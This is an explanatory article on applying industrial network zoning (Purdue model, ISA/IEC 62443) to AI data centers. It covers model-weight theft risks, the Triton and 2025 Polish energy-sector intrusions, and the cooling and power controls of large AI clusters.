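# Industrial zones and conduits in AI data center network design

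## Industrial zoning and the networks of an AI data center

An industrial control system is the set of computers and networks that run a physical process, such as a refinery or a power plant. Many devices in these systems are old, hard to patch and unable to check who sends them commands, so engineers rely heavily on dividing the network into parts and controlling what crosses between them. The Purdue model and ISA/IEC 62443, a series of international standards, guide most of this practice. The Purdue model ranks a plant's systems from the machinery up to the head office. ISA/IEC 62443 groups systems into *zones* and connects the zones by *conduits*, which have their own security requirements.

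A data center that trains AI models contains ordinary industrial equipment, such as transformers, pumps and chillers. The controls for this equipment are operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, and few dispute that industrial practice applies to them. Whether it also applies to the computing side is an open question. That side holds the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. There appears to be no published application of ISA/IEC 62443 to the computing side of an AI data center, so any such mapping is for now a proposal.

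### The Purdue model

The Purdue model began as a plan for connecting things. In the 1980s manufacturers wanted "computer integrated manufacturing" (CIM), a single information system running from the machine controllers to the order book. Theodore J. Williams, who directed a control laboratory at Purdue University in Indiana, chaired a committee that worked from 1986 to 1988 on a reference model for it, meaning an agreed general description that would fit any plant. Williams edited the report, dated May 1988, and the Instrument Society of America brought it out as a book in October 1989, according to Rathwell, in *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM*. (The same society, since renamed the International Society of Automation, is the ISA in ISA/IEC 62443.)

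The book's first chapter, the CIM Reference Model Committee's *Why a CIM Reference Model*, mostly lists goals: lower costs, a fast network across the whole site, a shared database, and live process data for "any employee with a need to know". The committee asked for data security twice, under databases and under networks, each time next to a demand for ready access. The list does not include separating the plant from the office, the use that later made the model famous.

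The levels follow from how control work divides. One level holds each machine steady from second to second, the level above it coordinates the machines, and the level above that schedules what the plant will make this week. Lower levels plan over shorter horizons and must respond faster. Each level breaks the commands it receives into smaller ones for the level beneath, and decisions are made at the lowest level that has the necessary information. In most models of the period, every module had exactly one supervisor. Williams and his colleagues saw no theoretical basis for commands between peers, although they allowed peers to share information.

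Current diagrams usually show six levels:

| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Corporate network | Company-wide servers, email, cloud services |
| 4 | Business network of the site | Production planning, inventory and shipping systems, office computers |
| 3 | Operations of the whole site | Historians (databases that log process readings), production management, maintenance systems |
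| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator screens, alarm servers, supervisory software |
| 1 | Local control | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices |
| 0 | Physical process | Valves, pumps, motors, sensors |

This layout follows *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, a guide from the security training institute SANS, and *OT Security Dozen Part 3*, from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the 62443 standards. SANS puts sensors at level 0, while ISAGCA puts them at level 1. The original committee gave the process itself no number and used a fifth level only for companies with several plants. *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, an essay from the security vendor Tripwire, adds that the early publication has the operator's console at level 1, while some current diagrams have operator screens at level 3. It recommends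 focusing on the boundaries instead of arguing over the numbers, which seems sensible because the numbers are only labels.

Both SANS and Tripwire stress that the model was not designed for security. It became useful for security because devices at lower levels, as SANS points out, act more directly on the process and have fewer defenses of their own. A valve controller that obeys any well-formed command needs protection from the network above it, and an engineer can use the levels to decide roughly where to put that protection.

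### The buffer between plant and office

For a long time, administrators protected the lower levels by keeping them disconnected from the office network, a separation called an air gap. According to SANS, businesses later wanted plant data for billing and optimization, and they expected remote access to lower labor costs and speed up repairs. Companies connected the two networks through firewalls and placed a *demilitarized zone* (DMZ) between the firewalls. A DMZ is a buffer network where every connection from either side ends, so none passes straight through. In a plant, it sits between levels 3 and 4, and many engineers call it level 3.5. SANS, Tripwire and Cisco, the network equipment maker, all note that the original model has no such layer.

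A DMZ lets office and plant computers exchange data without connecting to each other directly. If the head office wants the hourly temperatures of a furnace, for example, the historian at level 3 pushes a copy of the readings to a server in the DMZ, and the office pulls the copy from there. For software patches, the office side pushes them into the DMZ and the plant side pulls them out. ISAGCA warns against using a simple proxy for this job, since a proxy that relays traffic without inspecting it will also relay an attack.

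A DMZ also lets operators isolate the plant from the office network. If malware is spreading through the office, Cisco observes, an administrator can temporarily disable the DMZ and its firewalls to protect the plant until colleagues have cleaned up the office network. The weak point tends to be unclear responsibility for monitoring the DMZ. Tripwire describes it as a no man's land because plant staff assume that the IT department watches it, while the IT department is busy with its own alarms.

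The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a device at level 4 cannot connect directly to one at level 2 or below. It also recommends rules for outbound traffic as strict as those for inbound traffic, though practice varies a good deal. For stronger protection, a plant can install a *data diode*, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. If a diode between levels 2 and 3 lets readings pass up and nothing pass down, an intruder who has taken over level 3 cannot send commands through that link.

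Some practitioners think the model is obsolete. SANS reports a 2019 debate at an industrial security conference in which Brad Hegrat argued that "convergence killed it," because plants now send data to cloud services from several levels at once and a strict hierarchy no longer describes their networks. His opponent, Joel Langill, conceded that the model is probably dead as a network architecture but defended it as a description of how the parts of a plant fit together. SANS mostly sides with Langill, because plants still consist of sensors and actuators wired to controllers that pass data up a chain. This is a good defense of the model for factories, but it gives no reason to expect the same chain in a data center.

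### Zones and conduits

According to *IEC 62443 and zero trust*, an article in the trade magazine Control, the ISA committee that wrote the security standards introduced the zone and conduit model in 2007. Part 3-3 of the series, which sets technical requirements for whole systems, followed in 2013. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024) summarizes that part and recommends Cisco products for most of its requirements. A *zone* is a set of assets, grouped physically or by function, that share security requirements. Every asset in the control system must belong to a zone. A *conduit* is a logical group of the communication channels between two or more zones.

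Under 62443, a conduit is an object with its own entry, whereas an ordinary network diagram shows it only as a line between two boxes that nobody is responsible for. Cisco's *Segment the Network into Smaller Trust Zones* lists what belongs in the entry: the zones the conduit joins, the types of data flow it permits, and the policies that apply. A zone needs a clear border, and people and equipment cross that border as well as data. A contractor bringing in a USB stick is a form of access to the zone, even if no cable leads there.

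Writers use "conduit" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, the consultant Maximillian Kon defines a conduit as a group of assets devoted purely to communication, and allows hosts inside a single zone to communicate through one or more conduits. For Cisco, a conduit runs between zones. The difference matters more in a cluster of AI chips, where the network inside a zone is among the most expensive and powerful parts of the installation, than in a factory, where the network inside a production cell is small and cheap. Under Kon's definition, the cluster's network is a conduit with its own requirements, while under Cisco's it is just part of the zone.

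*Securing Industrial Networks Can–And Should–Be Simple*, an ISAGCA article by a Cisco manager, reduces the Purdue model, 62443 and NIST's guidance to one principle, which is to divide the network and set a policy for whatever crosses the boundaries. This is a fair summary for a busy plant manager, but it obscures a difference between levels and zones. Purdue levels are ordered, with commands going down and reports coming up, while zones are groupings that need not have any order.

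In Cisco's standard factory design, a zone can span several levels and share them with other zones. A "cell/area zone" covers one functional area of the plant and includes levels 0, 1 and 2. Devices inside it communicate freely. The welding and fabrication shops occupy the same three levels but are separate zones, and traffic between them is blocked unless explicitly allowed. The safety system, which shuts machinery down before it hurts anyone, has its own zone because its requirements are stricter than those of the systems around it.

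An owner can use the Purdue levels and the zone model separately. Factories had the levels for almost twenty years before the zone model appeared. NIST treats the Purdue model as one of several ways to divide a network. It also mentions dividing by management authority, level of trust, functional criticality, data flow or location, none of which requires a hierarchy of levels. In practice, levels and zones are usually used together, because IEC 62443 takes its reference diagram of a plant from the Purdue tradition, and many engineers have never seen one without the other.

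Part 3-2 of the series explains how an owner defines the zones. The owner identifies the system under consideration, makes a rough initial assessment of risk, and partitions the system into zones and conduits. If the risk exceeds what the owner will tolerate, the owner assesses each zone and conduit in detail and uses the result to set a security level for it to meet. The owner then documents the requirements and their assumptions, and whoever is accountable for the plant approves them. Kon complains that many people stop after the first partition, which they can copy from the standard's rules of thumb. He considers those rules correct but insufficient, because the detailed assessment may well change the partition.

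### Security levels and what they require

The *62443 security levels* describe the strength of attacker that a zone or conduit should resist. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. From level 2 upward the attacker means harm, and the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation grow with the number. (Cisco also lists a level 0, for no requirement at all.)

The standards use the scale in three ways. The *target* level is the level a zone needs, according to the risk assessment. The *capability* level is the level a product or system can provide by itself when properly configured. The *achieved* level is the level the installed system actually provides. A switch with a capability level of 3 can sit in a zone with a target of 3 and an achieved level of 1 if the installer left the factory password in place. A zone containing old controllers with almost no capability can still meet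 its target if the owner adds compensating measures, such as a well-placed firewall.

RAND, an American research organization, published a separate scale in 2024 for the protection of AI model weights. Its levels run from SL1 to SL5. 62443 also uses the abbreviation "SL" for its levels, but the two scales measure different things.

| Number | 62443 security level: what a zone or conduit should resist | RAND security level: who should fail to steal the weights |
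|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse | Amateurs |
| 2 | Deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation | Professionals who take opportunities as they come |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific skills, moderate motivation | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, specific skills, high motivation | Routine operations by the leading state cyber organizations |
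| 5 | No such level | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Levels in one column cannot be converted to levels in the other, although the rows look similar. Certifying a control room at 62443 level 4, for example, does not give it a RAND level. A 62443 level applies to a single zone or conduit, and an owner can set it separately for each type of requirement, so one zone might aim for level 3 on network separation and level 1 on secrecy. A RAND level describes how well a whole organization guards one asset against theft. ISAGCA's shorthand for 62443 level 4 is "nation states", which groups all state attackers together, whereas RAND splits them into two levels by how much they want the weights. All the 62443 levels also cover sabotage and interruption, which RAND's scale leaves aside.

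To reach its security level, a zone must meet criteria in seven categories, called *foundational requirements*. Identification and authentication control verifies the identity of users, which include programs and devices as well as people. Use control limits what those users may do. System integrity protects components and messages from unauthorized change. Data confidentiality protects information from disclosure. Restricted data flow governs which parts of the network may communicate. Timely response to events covers logging, monitoring and reaction to violations. Resource availability keeps essential functions running in bad conditions, such as when an attacker floods the network with traffic.

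Restricted data flow is the one that shapes a network's layout; ISAGCA goes as far as to call it the only one of the seven that applies to a network reference architecture. Its base is *segmentation*, the division of the network so that traffic has to pass a control point to get from one part to another. At the control point the standard adds three stricter rules, which WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance page for a supervisory software product, lists by name:

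- *Deny by default.* The boundary blocks all traffic except flows that someone has listed in advance. A forgotten connection therefore fails to work, where under the opposite rule it would stay open unnoticed.
- *Island mode.* The operator can cut all communication across the boundary, and the zone carries on with its work alone.
- *Fail closed.* If the boundary device itself breaks, traffic stops. A device that fails open lets everything through, so that an attacker only has to crash it.

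In part 3-3, plain boundary control applies from 62443 level 1, deny by default from level 2, and the other two from level 3. Another rule under the same heading bars general person-to-person messaging from industrial zones. Cisco gives email and social media as examples.

Denying traffic by default takes less work in a plant than it might seem. NIST notes that OT traffic is more predictable than office traffic. The same controllers send the same readings to the same supervisors for years, so a list of permitted flows will probably still be right a year later. Failing closed can disrupt operations, and Part 3-3 of the standard forbids security measures that harm the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports them. According to ISAGCA guidance, this rules out controls that would interfere with island mode or whose failure would leave operators unable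 to see or steer the process. A firewall may therefore isolate a zone when it fails, as long as the operators inside can still monitor and control their equipment.

### The path of one training job

An AI data center has several networks, and the easiest way to understand their purposes is to follow a job through them. A researcher might want to train a large language model on a few thousand *accelerators*, chips such as GPUs or TPUs that do the arithmetic of training and running models. She starts at a laptop on the corporate network, the office network that also carries email and payroll. From there she goes through a user-access layer, typically a gateway that checks her identity and a login server or web page behind it. She submits a job, which consists of code, a pointer to the training data and a request for a certain number of accelerators. A scheduler, the program that allocates the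 machines, puts the job in a queue and eventually picks the servers to run it.

Operators install software on those servers over the *management network*, which they also use to configure, monitor and restart servers and switches. Most servers carry a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, with its own network port. Through it an operator can turn the server off and on, replace its firmware (the software that runs before the operating system starts) and see its screen, even when the operating system has crashed. Operators could not run ten thousand machines without this kind of remote control. An intruder who reaches the management network gets the same powers, and the operating system's defenses cannot prevent their use.

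When training begins, training data stream in from storage. Each accelerator holds a copy of the model, or more often a slice of it, processes its share of the data and computes how the weights should change. The accelerators must then combine their results before any of them can start the next step. They do this over the *accelerator network*, the high-speed network that connects accelerators so that they can work on one job. The most common operation is the *all-reduce*, which sums values across all accelerators and gives each of them the total. Some model designs also need the *all-to-all*, in which each accelerator sends different data to each of the others.

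The accelerators in a cluster usually all wait for the slowest one, so a small delay on one link can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. To save time, many clusters use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. This is odd from a security standpoint, because most monitoring software runs in the operating system. Few firewalls could inspect traffic on the path at the required rate and with a short enough delay.

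The job periodically writes a *checkpoint* to storage. The checkpoint contains the current weights and the working values that the training method needs to resume. Hardware fails often in installations of this size, and after a failure the scheduler restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. A run that lasts months may leave many checkpoints. When training ends, someone copies the finished weights to other servers for testing and then to inference servers, which answer users' requests.

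An AI data center depends on power and cooling. Electricity comes in through transformers, switchgear and battery-backed supplies, and pumps and chillers remove the heat. Programmable controllers run the equipment and send data to operators' screens. These systems fit easily on a Purdue diagram, with pumps and breakers at level 0, controllers at level 1 and screens at level 2.

The computing side of an AI data center does not fit easily into a hierarchy of levels. Commands do travel down from the corporate network through the scheduler to the accelerators, but the heaviest traffic, for which the system exists, runs between devices on the same level. The risk at the bottom level also differs. A valve can injure people nearby but contains nothing to copy, whereas accelerators hold the model weights in memory for the whole job. Zones fit more easily because they need no order. Accelerators and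 the storage behind them hold the same weights and plausibly need similar protection, which is all the definition of a zone requires, though whether such a large zone is desirable is a separate question.

### What is worth stealing or sabotaging

The risk of weight theft sets an AI data center apart from a refinery, whose output can't be stolen through its network. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would be a two-terabyte file, which an attacker could copy out over an ordinary ten-gigabit link in about 27 minutes. Every stored checkpoint is a target of nearly the same value, especially the late ones. An attacker may also want the training data, or the training code and researchers' notes, which show a competitor how to build the next model. Inference servers also hold users' conversations.

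An AI data center changes the order of priorities that industrial practice assumes. According to Cisco, plant staff care first about safety, reliability and production. The security staff of an office network care about keeping information confidential and systems sound and available. In an AI data center, the office priorities apply to the computing side and the plant priorities apply to the pump room, sometimes in the same building.

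Because the accelerators work in step, an attacker can stall a training job by stalling a few servers, but the operators will notice within minutes. Tampering is harder to detect. An attacker who can write to storage can alter the training data or the weights in a checkpoint, and the job resumes from the altered copy without any error. The finished model may then behave differently in some narrow circumstance that no test covers. An intruder who controls the scheduler could also leave the job alone and use the accelerators for their own work.

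An attacker can stop a computing job by cutting off the coolant, without entering the computing networks. Densely packed accelerators overheat soon after it stops flowing, and the servers then slow down or switch themselves off.

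## Attacks on industrial plants in 2017 and 2025

Factories and power plants have used zones and buffer networks long enough for capable attackers to test them. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with software called Triton. On 29 December 2025, intruders sabotaged energy sites across Poland. In both cases the victims had divided their networks, but the intruders still got through, for different reasons.

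### Triton

Triton targeted the plant's safety system, a set of controllers that act without human approval and are separate from those that run the process. It worked on one model of safety controller, the Triconex, made by the French company Schneider Electric. An attacker who controls these devices can remove the plant's last automatic protection and then cause an accident by other means. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

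Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and the energy news outlet E&E News name the victim as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. But *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, by Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), says that nobody has confidently identified the company. The US government blames a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

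Slides from the Black Hat security conference show the incident spanning four networks: the office, a DMZ, the process controls and the safety system. This layout is close to the textbook design, and Gutmanis said the plant "on paper had a secure architecture".

The intruders crossed every boundary in the plant's network. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they entered by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall that faced the internet. Gutmanis's team found that the DMZ's firewall settings were also insecure, which let the intruders take over the DMZ and continue into the control network. There they used a historian and stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation, a computer from which engineers configure the plant's controllers. A historian is useful to intruders moving between networks because people on both sides of the DMZ want its data.

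The last boundary, between the process controls and the safety system, hardly existed. The workstation was connected to the safety controllers, and Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the victim had not properly segmented its safety network. The Black Hat slides list the usual reasons for such a connection, including data exchange, easier maintenance and lower cost. The controllers also had a physical key switch, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those that staff had left in "program" mode. Switching those controllers out of "program" mode would probably have protected them, even with badly configured firewalls.

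The controllers finally stopped Triton, partly by luck. Each controller compares the copies of its program on redundant processors. On 4 August the copies did not match, so six controllers shut the process down. The FBI attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware. A better-tested version might have stayed in place until the attackers wanted to use it.

The attack caused no physical damage, but it stopped production twice, for about a week in June and ten days in August. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown of the facility and puts the lost revenue in August at about $938,000. That loss seems too small for a complete shutdown, since E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, which makes the estimate less than an hour of sales. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which would explain some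 of the gap, but the estimate still looks too low to rely on.

There had been signs that the DMZ was not working. Gutmanis described remote sessions from the office network to the engineering workstations, which should be impossible if the DMZ ends every connection. The antivirus software had also flagged a known tool for stealing credentials. Phil Neray of CyberX, an industrial security company, told Dark Reading that neither the office IT team nor the plant team was clearly responsible for checking that the protections worked, which seems to fit Tripwire's complaint about the DMZ as a no man's land.

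### The Polish wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. The regional grid operator monitors and controls it remotely through a *remote terminal unit*, a controller that relays readings and commands. On 29 December 2025, intruders damaged equipment in the substations of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, published the main account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, in January 2026.

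Many of the farms had separate subnets for different equipment, but at each farm a single device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote maintenance. The gateway accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Some of these devices also had known vulnerabilities for long periods. The intruders wiped the devices on the day of the attack, so CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them.

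By then the intruders had administrator rights on the firewalls. They probably used these to obtain a maintenance account that could reach every subnet; without one, they could have rewritten the firewall rules. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, describes the result as access to all subnets, "segmentation or no segmentation". Dividing a network limits what an intruder can do from inside one part of it, but doesn't protect against someone who controls the device that enforces the division. In 62443 terms, the administration of a boundary device arguably needs requirements at least as strict as those of the most sensitive zone behind it. The same would apply in a data center, where one management system may configure every switch.

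Behind the firewall, the intruders found remote terminal units, protection relays and other devices that still had their factory passwords. They disabled many of these devices, some by corrupting the firmware. Some of the computers that displayed the operators' screens had a different password. The intruders failed to guess it and left those computers undamaged.

The link to the grid operator was better protected. Polish operators typically require substations to communicate with them over serial connections, using remote-control protocols, instead of an ordinary network link. According to CERT Polska, this requirement made it less likely that an intruder in a substation could attack the operator's network directly.

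The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the intruders' access also put generation at risk. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

### The Polish heat plants

On the same day, the intruders attacked a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Here too they entered through a remote-access gateway that required no second factor. The gateway led to *jump hosts*, machines that administrators must pass through to reach the rest of the network. Jump hosts are a standard precaution, but some of the gateway accounts had the jump host password stored in them, so a single login gave access to both. From there the intruders moved through the network by the same route as the staff, which made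 them hard to notice.

Suspicious activity in this plant's network went back to March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were behind all of it. The network's internal boundaries seem to have slowed the intruders very little once they had passed the gateway. On 29 December they started a *wiper*, software that destroys data. Security software on the individual computers noticed changes to decoy files and halted the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The intruders also destroyed data on the disks of at least one server, but the heat supply continued.

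CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reported that the attackers also hit a smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. This changed the account of the damage because the attackers had stopped a physical process there, shutting down a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

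Investigators took more than three months to work out how the intruders had reached this plant. The regional grid operator ran a private mobile network, closed to the public internet, to communicate with equipment at its customers' sites. One wind farm had a router with a SIM card for this network. The farm complied with the operator's rule about serial connections, which covered the link between the router and the remote terminal unit. No rule covered the router's administration interface, which was on a subnet that the compromised firewall managed.

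The private network allowed any device on it to contact any other, so the intruders could search it from the wind farm. They found a controller at the heat plant that had its own mobile modem, a factory password and connections to the plant's control systems. Once inside, they tried to log in to the plant's main firewall and tried again three days later. Both attempts failed, but the intruders were already behind the firewall.

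The two sites were linked only because both were customers of the same grid operator, and the link would not have appeared on either site's diagram of its own network. Under 62443, the heat plant's connection to the private network is a conduit, and its entry should list the permitted flows. An owner who filled in that entry would have had a reason to ask who else was on the network, though many would probably have trusted the operator and not asked. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat private mobile networks as untrusted. A plant that cannot check how such a network is set up should trust it no more than the internet. CERT Polska also recommends blocking contact between customer devices and allowing only listed flows into the plant, which applies the deny-by-default rule of 62443 to a link where it had been missing.

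CERT Polska links the attackers to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The lessons for network design are the same under either attribution.

### How common the weaknesses are

Finding the same exposed gateway at 30 farms suggests that this setup is common. But the intruders picked those farms, presumably because they could get in, so the share of all farms with this weakness could be much lower than the attacks suggest.

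CERT Polska surveyed several organizations besides the victims that use private mobile networks and found that the open configuration was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries. As a public response team, it has less reason than a security vendor to exaggerate the problem. But it gives neither the number of organizations surveyed nor the share with the fault, so a rate cannot be calculated from its findings.

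CERT Polska cites intelligence that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, US agencies reviewing the attack warned that the problem of factory-set passwords is not limited to particular vendors. Both matter for segmentation, because an attacker with a password that works at many sites can get into networks that have no cable between them.

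### The dispute over the Purdue model

Brad Hegrat and Joel Langill argued in 2019 over whether cloud links had made the Purdue model obsolete, and the debate has continued since. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes that such frameworks "were never designed for today's hyper-connected factories". It also criticizes them for giving little practical guidance on remote access for vendors, live data analysis or modern identity management systems. The Alliance prefers *zero trust*, an approach that does not trust users or devices based on their place in the network and requires them to prove their identity and permissions for each access.

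The Alliance accepts that the model is "useful for conceptual segmentation", which is close to what Langill defended. The two sides still disagree about how much the levels help an owner decide what to protect. Defenders of the model can answer that the levels sort equipment by consequence.

The 2017 Triton attack supports the defenders of the Purdue model, because an engineer using a Purdue diagram would have looked for trouble in the right places. The intruders moved from the office network through the DMZ to the process controls and then the safety system, and they could do more harm at each step.

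The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant supports the critics. The intruders entered at the bottom, through a controller with a modem, and from there reached the supervisory systems and other controllers. CERT Polska notes that attacks on industrial networks rarely start from a controller. The levels still explain why access to those controllers was dangerous, but a diagram with the outside world at the top doesn't show that someone could enter at level 1. If somebody knows about the modem link, zones handle this case better, because the link is a conduit wherever it enters the plant.

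Recent government guidance mostly deals with connections and zones. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the British cybersecurity agency produced with partners in six other countries, recommends the 62443 model for drawing trust boundaries. It also recommends that owners write a business case for every connection and name a senior person to accept the risk. Equipment inside the plant should initiate all connections, so the boundary needs no openings for inbound traffic. Outside vendors should connect through an intermediary in a DMZ, and links needed only occasionally should be off the rest of the time.

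In January 2026, the NCSC also warned that the edges of an industrial network are hard to find, giving the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no diagram. Seven months later, CERT Polska described how intruders had entered a heat plant over a mobile link. The NCSC's advice on intermediaries depends on their being secure, which it acknowledges by calling their security critical. The jump hosts at the large Polish plant were roughly this kind of intermediary, and they became the intruders' main route.

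Official guidance now covers zero trust as well. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and three federal departments published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, summarizes it in *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Guidance* (2026) as combining continuous access checks with network segmentation and layered controls. ISA published a document in 2024 on reaching zero trust goals through the 62443 standards, according to *Zero Trust in OT* by Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. The official bodies therefore seem to regard zero trust as an addition to zones, while the Cloud Security Alliance presents it more as a remedy for gaps in the old frameworks.

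Old equipment limits how fully a plant can adopt zero trust. Most of the Polish farms had remote terminal units with a built-in account named "Default", and identity checks cannot distinguish an intruder from an engineer when both use the same account. Some of these units could verify the digital signature on new firmware, but the feature was switched off and had a known flaw that let attackers bypass it. Until an owner replaces such devices, the checks they cannot perform have to happen at the boundary around them. The NCSC accepts this as a temporary measure and wants a timetable for replacement. Most data center servers can verify identities much better than a substation relay can, so a data center has less reason to rely on the boundary alone.

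### What incident reports leave out

Although case studies like these can show how a boundary fails, they cannot be used to estimate how often boundaries succeed, because an owner whose firewall blocks an intruder usually has nothing to investigate and little reason to publish. The sound firewall at the smaller heat plant is on record only because the intruders found another way in and CERT Polska examined the logs afterwards.

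Some failures also go unrecorded. When Triton first tripped a safety controller in June 2017, engineers attributed it to a mechanical fault, and the intruders stayed in the network for two more months. Gutmanis blamed an insufficient investigation by Schneider Electric. The company told Dark Reading that the customer had removed the equipment and sent it to a laboratory, and that the loss of power had cleared the memory, leaving no evidence of an attack.

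The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant nearly went unrecorded in the same way. Maintenance work was under way that morning, so the plant's managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the outage to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere. Staff had meanwhile reset the controllers to get the turbine running again, which shortened the outage but erased their logs.

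## Power and cooling controls in an AI data center

NIST counts building automation and environmental monitoring as OT, so its OT guide applies to the pumps, chillers and switchgear of a data center. This equipment often has the same weaknesses as factory equipment. Many operators still use controls that may be a decade or more old and lack modern defenses, according to *OT security*, a note from the research service Uptime Intelligence (O'Brien, 2025).

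An AI cluster installed in an existing building can inherit such controls. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta installed about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators in one of its traditional air-cooled data centers. The site has a supply of 150 megawatts (MW).

### Equipment and levels

A *building management system* (BMS) supervises most of the mechanical equipment in a data center and often the electrical equipment too. *Cooling distribution units* (CDUs) pump coolant through groups of racks and transfer the heat to the building's cooling loop. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until the generators start. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* lists most of the equipment in the table below. The table's Purdue levels are an interpretation.

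| Purdue level | Cooling | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Site-wide BMS servers, historian | Site-wide power monitoring and capacity planning |
| 2 | Screens and alarms for one hall or chiller plant | Screens and alarms for switchgear and generators |
| 1 | Controllers in chillers, CDUs and air handlers | Controllers for generators, batteries and transfer switches |
| 0 | Pumps, valves, fans, temperature and leak sensors | Breakers, batteries, generators, meters |

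The accelerators are harder to place. Programmers see them as computers, far above the plant in the network hierarchy, but they are also the plant's electrical load, like the motors in a factory, and software that lowers their power limits is controlling a physical process. The meters for that process are on the plant side and the accelerators are on the computing side, so an owner who wants to manage power this way can't completely separate the two sides.

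### How quickly a rack overheats

Meta budgeted 17.7 kilowatts (kW) for a rack of 16 earlier-generation H100 accelerators and 49.6 kW for a rack of 36 GB200s. GB200s need liquid cooling because each draws up to 1.2 kW.

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a rack as a single mass of metal and water. The rack gains heat from its jobs, loses a little to the room and loses the rest to the coolant. If the coolant stops and the loss to the room is small, the temperature *T* at first rises at a rate of roughly

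dT/dt ≈ P / (m × c)

where *P* is the power, *m* the mass that absorbs the heat and *c* the heat that one kilogram absorbs per degree.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates how fast a computing module in orbit heats up without cooling. The module draws 5,000 watts and has a mass of 25 kilograms, each of which absorbs 500 joules per degree. Its temperature therefore rises by 5,000 / (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second, which uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. On the ground, a 50 kW rack would warm at the same rate if 250 kilograms of metal and water absorbed the heat. A heavier rack would warm more slowly, although its chips would get hot before the rest. Nobody seems to have published a measured time for an AI rack on the ground, so the minute is only a rough guide.

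With so little time, the hardware has to cut its own power within seconds. Moving the work to other machines is too slow to save the chips. The cut-off does the same job as a refinery's safety system, and the Triton attack is a good reason to keep it out of reach of anyone who has taken over the BMS. If an intruder stops the pumps and the cut-off works, the operator loses computing time but probably no accelerators.

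An intruder could also do damage with ordinary valve commands. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* models a design in which six racks share one CDU and compete for its pump capacity, so opening the valves on some racks can leave the others with too little coolant. Opening a valve too fast can cause a pressure surge that the pipes can't withstand. Meta's building had no chilled water for the racks, so Meta paired each compute rack with its own air-assisted cooling racks. With this layout, a pump failure probably affects very few racks.

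### Power swings

An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs, and its total power use changes over minutes or hours. A large training job synchronizes its accelerators, so their power use rises and falls together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and they do so every few seconds.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the figures for a worked example. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle, a difference of 600 watts. Power supplies waste about a tenth of what they take in, so grid demand changes by 600 / 0.9 = 667 watts per chip. If 100,000 chips go idle at once, demand falls by 66.7 MW, more than twice the supply of one of Meta's 30 MW buildings. This is close to a worst case, because Ardestani and colleagues found that racks drift out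 of sync by milliseconds even in synchronized training, which smooths the total a little.

The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. Generators in distant parts of a large grid naturally tend to oscillate against each other at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Training steps that take one to ten seconds produce pulses in the same range, and a load that pulses near the grid's own frequency can amplify the oscillation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines this risk for three load patterns: brief dips, bursts of computing and a steady square wave.

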